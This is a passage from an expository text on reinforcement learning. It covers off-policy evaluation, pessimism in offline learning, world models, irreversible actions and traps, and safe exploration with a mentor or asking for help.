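Here n is the number of rounds, p is the old policy's probability of taking the recorded action, and match is 1 if the new policy would have taken the same action and 0 otherwise. For a policy that always takes B, the estimate is 60 / 0.1 / 1,000 = 0.6. The old policy took B with probability 0.1, so each recorded use of B stands for ten rounds.

B's plain average is also 0.6, so the weights make no difference here. They matter when the old policy's choices depended on the situation. Suppose an old robot took the lift with probability 0.8 when the building was quiet and 0.1 when it was busy. In 500 quiet deliveries it took the lift 400 times and was on time for 360. In 500 busy deliveries it took the lift 50 times and was on time for 15. The plain average is 375 out of 450, or 83 per cent. This overestimates how often a robot that always took the lift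 would be on time, because few of the recorded lift trips came from busy periods. Importance sampling gives (360/0.8 + 15/0.1) / 1,000, or 60 per cent.

This assumes that the probabilities are right and that the record includes everything that influenced both the choice and the result. If a human operator sent the old robot to the lift only after seeing that the lift was empty, but this wasn't recorded, the estimate will be too high.

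The method also needs coverage, which is the extent to which the records contain the actions the agent wants to judge. If the old policy had never chosen B, the records would contain no payouts from B, and no reweighting could produce an estimate. A million more rounds under the same policy wouldn't help. If the old policy chose B only rarely, an estimate exists but is unreliable:

| Old policy's probability of B | Expected uses of B in 1,000 rounds | Typical error in the estimate of 0.6 |
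|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.77 |

If the old policy chose B with probability 0.01, 15 uses of B with 11 payouts would give an estimate of 1.1, which is higher than any possible payout rate. Long tasks have the same problem even if the old policy tried every action. If it chose by coin toss at each of ten junctions, only about one recorded run in 1,024 would follow the new policy's route.

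Predicting the reward can reduce this error. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) analyses an estimate that starts from the predicted reward of the new policy's action in every round. Where the records contain that action, it adds (reward − prediction) / p. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 0.5 for B. The 100 uses of B earned 60 points instead of the predicted 50, so the estimate is 0.5 + 10 / 0.1 / 1,000 = 0.6. The typical error falls from 0.08 to 0.05, because the large weights now multiply only the difference between the reward and the prediction.

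The estimate is called "doubly robust" because it is right on average if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. If the analyst wrongly believes that the old policy chose B with probability 0.2, importance sampling gives 0.3. The doubly robust estimate is still 0.6 if the prediction was 0.6, and 0.55 if the prediction was 0.5. In general, its average error is the product of the two mistakes, so it is small when both are small.

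Dudík and colleagues tested the methods on nine public classification datasets. For each example, they picked one label at random and revealed only whether it was correct. Predictions from a simple linear model were badly biased. Importance sampling and the doubly robust estimate were both right on average, and the doubly robust estimate varied less. Because the researchers picked the labels at random, they knew the exact probability of each choice. In real records, these probabilities are often not known exactly.

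If the old policy never took an action, the correction never applies and the doubly robust estimate is simply the model's prediction.

### Predicting from similar actions

A neural network that estimates action values will produce a number for any action, including one absent from its training data. If a robot has driven down ramps of 2 and 4 degrees, its estimate for a ramp of 3 degrees is probably good. Its estimate for 20 degrees could be badly wrong, and the error cannot be detected from the number alone. This method assumes that the untried action resembles the recorded ones in whatever affects the reward.

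The errors do more damage because the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose it knows that one well-tested action is worth 1, and it also has ten untried actions that are each worth 0. Its estimates for the untried actions have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero, but the highest of the ten estimates is 1.54 on average, and the agent picks a worthless action over the tested one 82 per cent of the time.

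In tasks with many steps, Q-learning spreads an overestimate from one state to the states that lead to it, because each update uses the highest estimate in the next state. Because a network's estimates for different actions are linked, these updates can further raise the estimates for untried actions, and the values may grow without limit.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed how badly this can turn out. They studied offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything itself. The task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The algorithm, DDPG, trains one network to estimate action values and another to choose actions with high estimates. One DDPG agent practised on the task and another learned only from the records, in three versions of the experiment:

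- The records covered a whole training run of a million steps, with large random changes to the actions to make the data varied.
- Both agents learned at the same time from the records the practising agent was producing, again for a million steps.
- The records were a million steps by an agent that had already become an expert.

In all three versions, the agent that learned only from records did much worse than the agent that produced them. The result is most striking when the two learned simultaneously, because they used the same algorithm and the same data, yet there was a large gap in every trial. The agent that produced the records acted on its own overestimates and saw the results, whereas the agent that learned only from records could overestimate actions that the other never took. When the records came from an expert, the agent learning from them soon switched to actions the expert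 had not taken, and its value estimates diverged.

*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar pattern in Atari games, where standard algorithms did worse than the single policy that had supplied their data. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), an agent learned from the records of a moderately good Hopper policy. Although it used the lower of two networks' estimates, a standard precaution against overestimation, its predicted return was about 26 trillion too high. With 20 networks, the prediction was 885,000 too high.

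One remedy is to stay close to the recorded actions. Fujimoto and colleagues' method, BCQ, trains a network to propose actions like those in the records, adjusts them slightly and takes the one with the highest estimated value. It was the only method they tested that matched or beat the policy behind the data in every task. It also did much better than a demonstrator that acted at random 30 per cent of the time, so it did more than copy the recorded actions.

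### Scoring uncertain actions low

Another remedy is pessimism, or scoring an uncertain action near the bottom of its plausible range. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, point out that this takes the bonus that optimistic agents add for uncertainty and subtracts it instead. With the earlier records of levers A, B and C, the two rules give these scores:

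| Lever | Record | Average plus bonus | Average minus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 of 50 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| B | 2 of 5 | 1.76 | −0.96 |
| C | 9 of 45 | 0.65 | −0.25 |

The optimistic agent pulls B and the pessimistic agent pulls A. B is the better lever, so the pessimistic agent chooses wrongly here, but pessimism limits how much it can lose. If every true value lies within its plausible range, the chosen action is worth at least its own low score, which is at least as high as the best action's low score. The best action's low score is below its true value by at most twice that action's bonus, so the agent loses at most that amount.

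Jin and colleagues proved the same kind of bound for tasks with many steps, where the loss is at most twice the sum of the bonuses along the best policy's path. The records therefore need to cover what the best policy would do, but not the bad actions. If they contain little about the best policy's actions, as with lever B, the bound allows a large loss. Without pessimism, any poorly covered action can mislead the agent if its estimate happens to be too high. Jin and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better in a class of problems with a linear structure.

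Neural networks have no simple count of how often the agent has tried an action, so Kumar and colleagues built pessimism into the training. Their method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), minimizes

α × (average value of the policy's actions − average value of the recorded actions) + the usual prediction error

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Training pushes down the estimates for actions the policy favours and pushes up the estimates for recorded actions. If the policy favours recorded actions, the two pushes largely cancel. If it favours an action that the records lack, the estimate falls until the agent no longer prefers it. Kumar and colleagues proved that with a large enough α the policy's estimated value is no higher than its true value, although their proof doesn't cover deep networks in general. On the Hopper records that had produced an error of 26 trillion, CQL's estimate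 was 7.5 too low.

The next table gives Hopper scores on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. SAC is a standard algorithm that does not lower its value estimates for unrecorded actions.

| Source of the records | SAC | Copying the recorded actions | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.7 | 109.0 | 109.9 |
| Moderately good policy | 0.8 | 29.0 | 58.0 |
| Random policy and expert, mixed | 5.6 | 10.1 | 110.5 |

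Copying works well if the records come from an expert. CQL's advantage is largest on the mixed records, because CQL can use the rewards to tell good actions from bad ones.

Too much pessimism makes an agent reject good actions along with unknown ones. In a version of CQL that only pushed estimates down, the estimate for the moderately good policy's records was 157 too low, rather than 7.5 too low. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) reduce this problem by using rewards from several consecutive recorded steps, so the agent relies less on its own estimates. They prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as the one that collected the data.

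### Trying actions in a learned simulator

A world model predicts what an agent will observe next from its present observation and its action. Engineers train such models on recordings, often videos of robots at work, and an agent can then try an action inside the model without moving. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) describes how to test a robot's policy in this way:

1. Start from a real camera image and a task instruction.
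2. Let the policy pick an action.
3. Let the model predict the next image.
4. Give the predicted image to the policy, and repeat until the end of the task.

A person or another AI model then judges from the predicted video whether the robot succeeded.

Each prediction becomes the input for the next, so errors build up. If every step had an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious error, only 37 per cent of 100-step predictions would be free of them. Planning inside the model increases the effect of its errors. Suppose the model wrongly predicts, for one route in a thousand, that the robot can drive through a closed glass door. A robot that picked a route at random would almost never choose that one, but a robot that searches all thousand for the fastest probably will, for the same reason that the highest of ten noisy estimates tends to be too high. Penalizing uncertain predictions helps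 here too.

World models have recently become good at ranking policies. *RoboScape* (2025) reported a correlation of 0.953 between its results and those of an ordinary simulator, but only for versions of one policy on a single lifting task. *RoboWorld* (2026) repeated RoboArena, a real-world comparison of general-purpose robot policies, inside a world model. Its ranking of eight policies closely matched the real one and took 100 hours on an H100 GPU. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the predicted and real success rates of six policies had a correlation of 0.983 over 540 evaluations. This test was easier in one respect, because the model received each policy's whole sequence of actions, so the policies didn't have to react to predicted images.

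A model can rank policies correctly and still get their success rates wrong. For example, predictions of 50, 70 and 90 per cent correlate perfectly with true rates of 20, 40 and 60 per cent. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look easier than they were. *DreamTrue* (2026) traces much of this overestimation to earlier models often showing the robot completing the task after a failed grasp. Its own model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. In the tests by *PrimeSim* (2026), by contrast, an existing model underestimated the success rates of the three best of eight policies by 12 to 18 points, while the new model ranked all eight correctly with an average error of 2.8 points. *DreamTrue* and *PrimeSim* both compared their predictions with results from a conventional simulator rather than a real robot.

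The test situations were mostly familiar, which is the main weakness of this evidence for a robot in an unforeseen building. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), for example, took its starting positions from the range its model had trained on. Even on familiar kinds of work, accuracy on one task may not carry over to another. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared six world models on sweeping up trash and collecting clothes, and found that the most accurate model depended on the task and the measure used. A world model is useful for judging a new lift only if the lift works like the ones in the recordings, so the recordings still need to cover similar situations.

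### Asking people about hypothetical behaviour

A world model might correctly predict that a robot will end up at the bottom of a stairwell, but the agent still needs to know how bad that is. A person can say so without anyone having to push a robot down the stairs. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built a method called ReQueST around this idea:

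1. Train a world model on recorded behaviour, such as random actions.
2. Use it to create examples of behaviour that may never have happened.
3. Ask a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Train several neural networks to predict the labels, then create new examples and ask again.
5. Once the predictions are good enough, let an agent plan with them.

The ideal question would be the one with the highest value of information, but calculating that is intractable. ReQueST instead creates four kinds of query:

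- Behaviour on which the networks disagree most, since a label is likely to change their predictions.
- Behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which exposes cases where the networks wrongly reward something useless or harmful.
- Behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which supplies examples of unsafe states.
- Behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled so far.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a square map and avoid a trap. During training it started in the corner farthest from the trap, and at test time it started in the corner nearest to it. Two comparison methods queried only behaviour that the agent had carried out in training, so they learned nothing about the trap, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. ReQueST could query any point on the map. It learned to recognize every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

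The queries also corrected a mistake before the agent acted on it. The networks had learned from a few demonstrations that moving up and to the right was good, so they predicted high rewards far beyond the goal. ReQueST therefore generated a query about the far corner, and the answer "neutral" removed the error. In a car racing game, the queries about low-reward behaviour mattered most, because the car seldom left the road in the ordinary training data.

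ReQueST needs a model that can generate the relevant situations and people who can judge them. The experiments made both easy, because a program with access to the true rewards stood in for the person, and in the map test the researchers wrote the rules of movement into the model instead of having it learn them. Real people may struggle to label a strange image or a plan whose effects take years to appear. Collecting data for the world model can also be dangerous, although Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe demonstrations instead of random actions. ReQueST lost its advantage in the map test and a test with handwritten digits when the researchers measured performance under the training conditions. Asking about real behaviour worked as well or better there. ReQueST kept its advantage in the car racing game, even though the training and test conditions were the same.

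### Why optimism and pessimism can both be right

UCB1 and R-MAX score uncertain actions high, while CQL scores them low. The better approach depends on whether the agent can correct an overestimate by trying the action.

An agent that can keep learning soon corrects an overestimate by acting on it, but an underestimate can last because the agent avoids the action, as in the hot stove effect. Fujimoto and colleagues note that the errors that ruined their offline agents might even help an agent that keeps learning, by leading it to explore. An agent that has only records can correct neither error. It picks the action with the highest estimate, so overestimates affect its choices more, and it repeats any resulting bad choice for as long as people use the policy.

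The difference can be large in the lever example. Suppose A gives a point half the time and, in the worst case, B never gives one again. A UCB1 agent that keeps learning would pull B ten times before returning to A, losing about 5 points. An agent that had to choose one lever from the records and pull it 1,000 times would lose 500 points by choosing B. If B instead gives a point 80 per cent of the time, always choosing A loses 300 points over 1,000 pulls. The agent that keeps learning can avoid most of that loss by trying B, so it has good reason to be optimistic.

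An agent with an accurate belief about its environment would need neither optimism nor pessimism, which are simpler substitutes for the Bayes-adaptive calculation. That calculation already includes how the agent could later use the result of an action. An agent can also switch from pessimism to optimism, first learning a cautious policy from records and then exploring once it can act. Kim and Oh's method is partly meant for this transition, since an agent that begins with very low estimates for everything unfamiliar will be slow to try anything new.

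An agent can't rely on trial and error if its first mistake could be permanent, as when a robot falls down a stairwell. Pessimism can therefore suit an agent that learns as it acts, particularly if it can ask a mentor (a person or trusted system) to choose an action when it is unsure.

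## Actions that cannot be undone

In the earlier lever example, trying the unknown lever was worthwhile in a game of three rounds or more, because after a failure the agent could go back to the known lever, which always pays 0.5. Now suppose the unknown lever still has a 0.3 probability of always paying 1, but otherwise breaks the machine, so that neither lever ever pays again. Over n rounds, the expected total is 0.3n from trying the unknown lever and 0.5n from staying with the known one, so trying it is worse on average however long the game lasts.

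Let p be the probability that the unknown lever is the good kind. If the agent can go back, trying the lever is worthwhile when p is above 1/(n + 1), which is about 1 per cent in a game of 100 rounds. If it can't go back, p has to be above 50 per cent, however long the game lasts. A longer game normally favours exploration, but when the agent can't go back, the possible loss grows as fast as the possible gain.

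Knowing in advance which kind of lever it is would still be worth 0.15n. But the agent can't get this benefit by pulling the lever, because by the time it learns that the lever is the bad kind, the machine is broken. The broken machine is a trap, meaning a state or set of states that the agent cannot leave and where it can get little reward.

### Assuming that every state can be reached again

Most reinforcement learning theory rules out traps by assumption. A common assumption is that the environment is ergodic, which Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, define to mean that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other with probability 1. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that most methods with performance guarantees either make an assumption like this or accept many fatal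 mistakes during training.

Cohen and colleagues argue that assuming ergodicity is more dangerous than many other assumptions that are only roughly true, because an algorithm that relies on it doesn't account for exactly the mistakes that matter most when it is false. Many useful theories rest on rough assumptions. An algorithm designed for noise with a bell-shaped distribution, for instance, often works nearly as well when the real noise has a slightly different shape.

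*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses a different condition, called recoverability. Compare an agent that acts perfectly from the start with one that acts as badly as possible for a while and then switches to acting perfectly. The environment is recoverable if the difference in the rewards they can expect after the switch shrinks towards zero the later the switch happens. The paper shows that this depends on how the agent discounts future rewards. Suppose a delivery robot that falls into a stairwell can climb out, but only after 50 moves. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards 50 moves away count for 0.5 per cent as much as immediate ones, so the fall is almost as bad as a permanent one. With a discount factor of 0.999, they count for 95 per cent as much, so the fall is a minor delay.

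### Heaven or Hell

Without some such assumption, no algorithm can guarantee good results. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of an agent's two actions leads to a reward of 1 on every later step and the other to a reward of 0 on every later step, and the agent has no way to tell which is which.

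If the agent always takes the left-hand action first, there is an environment in which its regret after T steps is about T. If it always takes the right-hand action first, its regret is about T in the same environment with the actions swapped. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is about T/2 in both. Regret grows linearly in every case, and a cleverer algorithm would not help because the two environments look identical until the agent has made its only important choice.

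An agent therefore needs extra help, such as prior knowledge of which actions are dangerous or a mentor it can ask. Another option is to judge the agent by a more lenient standard.

### Optimal from wherever the agent ends up

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proposed a standard of this kind. Let h be everything that has happened to the agent so far, V*(h) the best value that any policy could achieve from that point, and V(h) the value of the agent's own policy from the same point. Values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of some class,

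V*(h) − V(h) → 0

as time goes on. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to zero, which allows serious mistakes to continue forever as long as they take up a shrinking share of the agent's time.

Both values are calculated from the agent's present position, so a robot lying at the bottom of a stairwell meets the standard, just as it meets the guarantee for R-MAX. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and think it is probably unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with traps.

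The standard is lenient about past mistakes but requires a great deal of exploration. Lattimore and Hutter consider an environment in which "up" pays 0.5 and "down" pays nothing. An agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal there must eventually stop choosing "down" many times in a row. But in a second environment, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 on every later step, and until the agent completes such a run, the two environments look the same. An agent that has stopped trying long runs never discovers the reward. Lattimore and Hutter conclude that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, at least with any ordinary form of discounting.

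An agent can avoid this problem by exploring at random with a probability that shrinks over time. Inq, which starts exploratory expeditions at random, is strongly asymptotically optimal with standard discounting. BayesExp and a version of Thompson sampling are weakly asymptotically optimal.

### Trying everything

Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent that explores enough to meet this standard will eventually be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. Their theorem's main condition, the No Heaven assumption, is that the agent's real environment never lets it reach a point after which it gets close to the maximum reward on almost every step. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often.

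The central step is the "Try Everything" lemma. Take any computable plan of action, of any fixed length, and any recognizable situation that keeps recurring. The lemma states that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will carry out that plan from that situation infinitely often, with probability 1. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the agent carries out the plan only nine times, although it keeps getting the opportunity.
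2. Imagine a second environment that is the same as the real one, except that the tenth attempt brings the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never makes a tenth attempt, so it sees the same things in both environments and behaves the same way in both.
4. In the second environment, it therefore keeps passing up the maximum reward. By the No Heaven assumption, what it gets instead stays below the maximum by some fixed margin.
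5. The gap between its value and the best possible value does not go to zero in the second environment, so the agent was not asymptotically optimal after all.

Suppose the robot often passes the top of a stairwell, and driving forward for five moves from there destroys it at least 1 per cent of the time. By the lemma, the robot will keep making this attempt as long as it survives and the stairwell stays open. Its chance of surviving is at most 37 per cent after 100 attempts and below 1 per cent after 500, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue. So, with probability 1, the robot either is destroyed or eventually stops getting recognizable opportunities to destroy itself.

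Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer destroy itself "incapacitated". They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its normal ability to reach that state. The word doesn't always fit, since a building manager who fences off a stairwell removes one danger without harming the robot. But the theorem applies to every kind of event, so the same argument covers the lift shaft, the car park and any other danger.

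For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the result covers only situations that take up a lasting share of the agent's time. It would not apply to a robot that passes the stairwell at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, because those visits, though infinitely many, are too rare.

One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent has to find out, because if flying would bring the maximum reward forever, an agent that never jumps will always fall short of the best policy.

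### How much the theorem covers

The theorem sets no time limit. If the robot attempted the stairwell at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, its hundredth attempt would come at step 10¹⁰⁰. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent could in principle work safely for longer than anyone would use it.

It also applies only to agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including very strange ones, such as a building where the tenth fall down the stairs is rewarded forever. UCB1 and DQN have no such guarantee. An agent that gives zero probability to rewards for falling downstairs doesn't need to test the idea, and the theorem doesn't imply that it will. The result is therefore an argument against asymptotic optimality as a goal for agents in dangerous places, and Cohen and colleagues use it to call for a different goal in research on safe exploration.

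Cohen and colleagues report that the known designs (Inq, BayesExp and the Thompson sampling agent) all explore in a way that gets them destroyed or incapacitated, whether or not the No Heaven assumption holds.

### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

An agent that simply maximizes expected reward can avoid this outcome. The best-known theoretical example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It assigns a probability to every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer could run it exactly. Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it is not, because it eventually stops exploring. Orseau called this the "good enough effect". The agent's current behaviour earns enough reward that it expects no net gain from further experiments.

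Cohen and colleagues give a small example. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives no reward until some unknown step i, and a reward of 1 on every step from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to its rewards starting at step i, counting from 0, so the probability that they start at the first step is 1/4. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 on every step has a value of 1.

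If the agent tries action 1 at the first step and goes back to action 0 after a failure, its expected value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

which is better than the 0.5 it would get by never trying. Now suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting time up to 100, and the probability that action 1 will ever pay falls to 1/103. Even if the agent waits as long as it likes before trying again, the value of that attempt is at most

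(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 = 0.455

so the agent does better to stay with action 0. The same calculation shows that a failure at step 8 would already have been enough to end its experiments.

If action 1 starts giving reward at step 200, the agent will never find out and will lose half a point on every step from then on. Nothing dangerous could have happened in this example, so stopping has only a downside. The same behaviour could keep the robot from falling down an open stairwell. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable given their theorem.

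### Beliefs that prevent exploration

How soon a Bayesian agent stops exploring depends on its prior, the belief it starts with. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a bad enough prior can keep the agent from exploring at all. For any computable policy, such as always using the front entrance, and any small positive number ε, the paper constructs a "dogmatic prior" under which AIXI follows that policy as long as it expects the policy to be worth more than ε.

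The construction adds to the agent's belief an environment that behaves exactly as the agent would otherwise expect while it follows the chosen policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. The prior makes this environment 1/ε times as probable as everything else the agent considers. If the chosen policy is to use the front entrance and ε is 0.01, the agent is 99 per cent sure that using another door will end all reward. Rewards are at most 1, so the agent values using another door at less than 0.01, and it keeps to the front entrance if it values that at more than 0.01.

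The agent's experience never corrects the belief, because both explanations predict the same observations as long as the agent follows the policy. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the odds at 99 to 1. The agent that stopped pulling lever B was stuck for the same reason, since only pulling B could have changed its belief.

Leike and Hutter prove that some priors make AIXI perform almost as badly as the worst possible agent when another prior is used to score it. Maximizing expected reward, even over every computable environment, therefore guarantees little by itself. They designed these priors to cause trouble, and their proof does not show that a sensible designer would choose one by accident. A belief that some actions lead to permanent disaster is also sometimes correct. If the building has an open stairwell, a designer would want the robot's prior to make it afraid of the stairwell. But the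 agent can't tell whether such a fear is justified without taking the action it fears.

Exploring more, as Inq and BayesExp do, would let the agent overcome a bad prior, but it would also expose the agent to every trap. Researchers have therefore looked for ways for the agent to learn about dangerous actions without taking them blindly.

### Exploring only where return is likely

A robot can limit its exploration to places it will probably be able to leave. Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel proposed one such method in 2012. Their agent considers only policies that, given its current beliefs, let it return to its starting point with at least a chosen probability. Among these policies, it chooses the one it expects to be most useful for exploration.

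Matteo Turchetta, Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause proposed a related method in 2016, in which the agent starts with a small set of states that it knows to be safe. It measures conditions there, predicts conditions in neighbouring states, and adds a neighbour to the set only if it is very probably safe and the agent can get there and back. A robot that had driven on ramps of 2 and 3 degrees might then try 4 degrees, and would notice its wheels starting to slip long before it reached a ramp of 20 degrees. The method assumes that danger changes gradually from one state to the next. It also assumes that the agent knows where each move leads and is unsure only about which states are dangerous. A robot in a building with unfamiliar lifts and one-way doors might not know where each move leads.

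Under any rule like this, small risks can add up over many trips. The rule can also be too strict, because a robot that must always be able to return would never go through a one-way door, even if it led to a floor where the robot could work more usefully for the rest of its life. Nothing the robot does is fully reversible, since every trip wears out its battery a little. The designer therefore has to decide which changes matter.

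### Leaving exploration to a mentor

An agent can also let a mentor do the exploring. Cohen and colleagues designed such an agent, called Mentee, which keeps one belief about its environment and another about the mentor's policy. On each step, it either lets the mentor choose the action or takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current belief.

Mentee asks for help at random, and asks more often when it expects to learn more. The probability of asking is

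Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min(1, η × gain(m, k)/m)

where the sum runs over every whole number m from 1 upwards and every k from 0 to m − 1. Here gain(m, k) is the information that the agent expected, k steps ago, to gain from letting the mentor act for m steps in a row, and η is a constant that sets how readily it asks. The weights 1/(m²(m + 1)) add up to exactly 1, so the result is a valid probability. Including estimates from the last few steps makes it likelier that the mentor stays in charge for long enough to show the agent a whole sequence of actions.

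Cohen and colleagues proved that the probability that Mentee asks for help goes to zero, and that the value of its policy eventually at least matches the value of the mentor's. The first result holds because asking at a fixed rate forever would yield unlimited information, but the agent's starting beliefs contain only a finite amount of uncertainty to resolve. The second holds because the agent eventually predicts accurately what both its own policy and the mentor's would earn, and would switch to the mentor's if it were better.

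Mentee can also do better than its mentor, as it did in a test on a 10-by-10 grid. Reward dispensers stood at least five moves from the start and gave 1 point 75 per cent of the time. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of being a trap, where the agent received −30 on every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than BayesExp, Inq, a Thompson sampling agent and the mentor. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help on 6.7 per cent of its steps.

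The test favoured Mentee because the grid was small, the agents knew in advance what kinds of cell there could be, and the mentor never made a fatal mistake. The guarantee makes exploration as safe as the mentor, but Mentee may still walk into a trap while exploiting if it wrongly believes an action is good. The guarantee still holds in that case, because Mentee's value is then compared with what the mentor could achieve from inside the trap.

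If the mentor could recognize every dangerous action, it would be simpler and better to let the agent explore for itself and have the mentor veto those actions. Cohen and colleagues accept this, but they expect vetoes to fail in complicated environments. A careful mentor might never carry out some long, unfamiliar sequence of actions, yet still not recognize it as dangerous when the agent proposes it. An agent that follows what the mentor does avoids such sequences without anyone having to identify them.

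### More cautious ways of using a mentor

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning gives a stronger guarantee in a simpler setting. The agent knows that its environment is one of a finite number of Markov decision processes, each with a finite number of states. According to Cohen and colleagues, the agent takes an action in a state only if it has already seen the mentor take it there. If the mentor never does anything unsafe and has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's average regret, measured against the best policy, goes to zero as its discount factor approaches 1.

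The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task. Suppose it takes the fastest route to an office once in twenty trips and other safe routes the rest of the time. An agent that has seen all of these routes can learn to take the fastest one every time. However, the agent has to learn about each state separately. This works for a grid, but a robot's camera may never record exactly the same view twice.

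*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses the danger that remains when Mentee acts for itself. Its agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across a set of plausible environments. A designer can make the agent more cautious by enlarging the set. If it is cautious enough, it is very unlikely to cause any event that has never happened before, including disasters that nobody thought to list. An agent this cautious would rarely explore on its own, so it also asks a mentor for help, less and less often over time. Plaut and colleagues point out that the reward guarantee, like Mentee's, compares the agent with the mentor only from the position the agent has already reached.

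### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

Plaut and colleagues use a stricter comparison. The mentor and the agent each start from the same state and act for T steps, and regret is the difference between their expected total rewards. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1, however well it behaves in Hell. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent can keep both this regret and its number of requests for help growing more slowly than T, even with infinitely many states and no resets.

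The proof requires what they call local generalization. Suppose the robot is in state s and follows the advice that the mentor gave in an earlier state s′. Its chances of ending up in each possible next state must then differ from those under the mentor's advice for s by at most L × distance(s, s′), where L is a constant. Advice from a very similar state is therefore nearly as good as fresh advice. On each step, the agent works as follows:

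1. An ordinary learning algorithm, trained on the mentor's past answers, proposes an action.
2. The agent looks through the unfamiliar states in which it has asked for help, and finds the nearest one where the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that state is farther away than a threshold, the agent asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do.
4. If it is close enough, the agent takes the proposed action. It also occasionally asks the mentor anyway, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

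The total risk has to shrink, which is harder than shrinking the average risk per step. A one-in-a-million chance of disaster on each step adds up to a 63 per cent chance over a million steps. The algorithm controls the total because the agent makes few mistakes, and only in familiar states, where each does little harm. If a single number describes the state and T is a million, the agent makes roughly T^(1/4) = 32 mistakes. The threshold is T^(−1/2) = 0.001, so each mistake adds at most 0.001L to the risk of disaster, and together they add about 0.03L. A disaster can lose the agent up to T points, so the regret is roughly 32,000L out of a million.

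In general, if a state is described by n numbers, the limits on regret and on requests both grow as

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

ignoring constants and logarithms. This is always slower than T, but only slightly slower when n is large, because the mentor's answers have to cover a space that grows very quickly with n.

| Numbers describing a state | Requests allowed in a million steps | Steps before the limit falls to 1 in 100 |
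|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 530,000 | 10⁴⁴ |

These are upper limits, and an agent may need much less help in practice. Still, a camera image consists of thousands of numbers, so the guarantee means little for a robot that works directly from images. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that recorded examples could replace many of the requests for help.

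The assumption about similar states is also harder to satisfy than it looks. An open glass door and a closed one can look almost the same to a camera, but advice to drive straight on is good only for the open one. Plaut and colleagues discuss a medical example, in which a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer. They argue that if the risk did jump at 3 mm, the two spots would not be similar under a good description of the cases. The difficulty then lies in measuring the distance between states. The agent doesn't need to know the full description, but it must judge accurately how unfamiliar its present state is, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is a major open problem.

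The agent also isn't guaranteed to outperform its mentor, because the algorithm doesn't use the rewards the agent receives. If the mentor always takes a slow route, the agent may do so too.

### Abstaining when nobody can help

Giving each agent a human mentor may become impractical as the number of agents grows. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that has no mentor but can always decline to act. In every round, the agent sees a situation and either abstains, which always earns 0, or follows a policy it already has, which earns at most 1 but may lose any amount.

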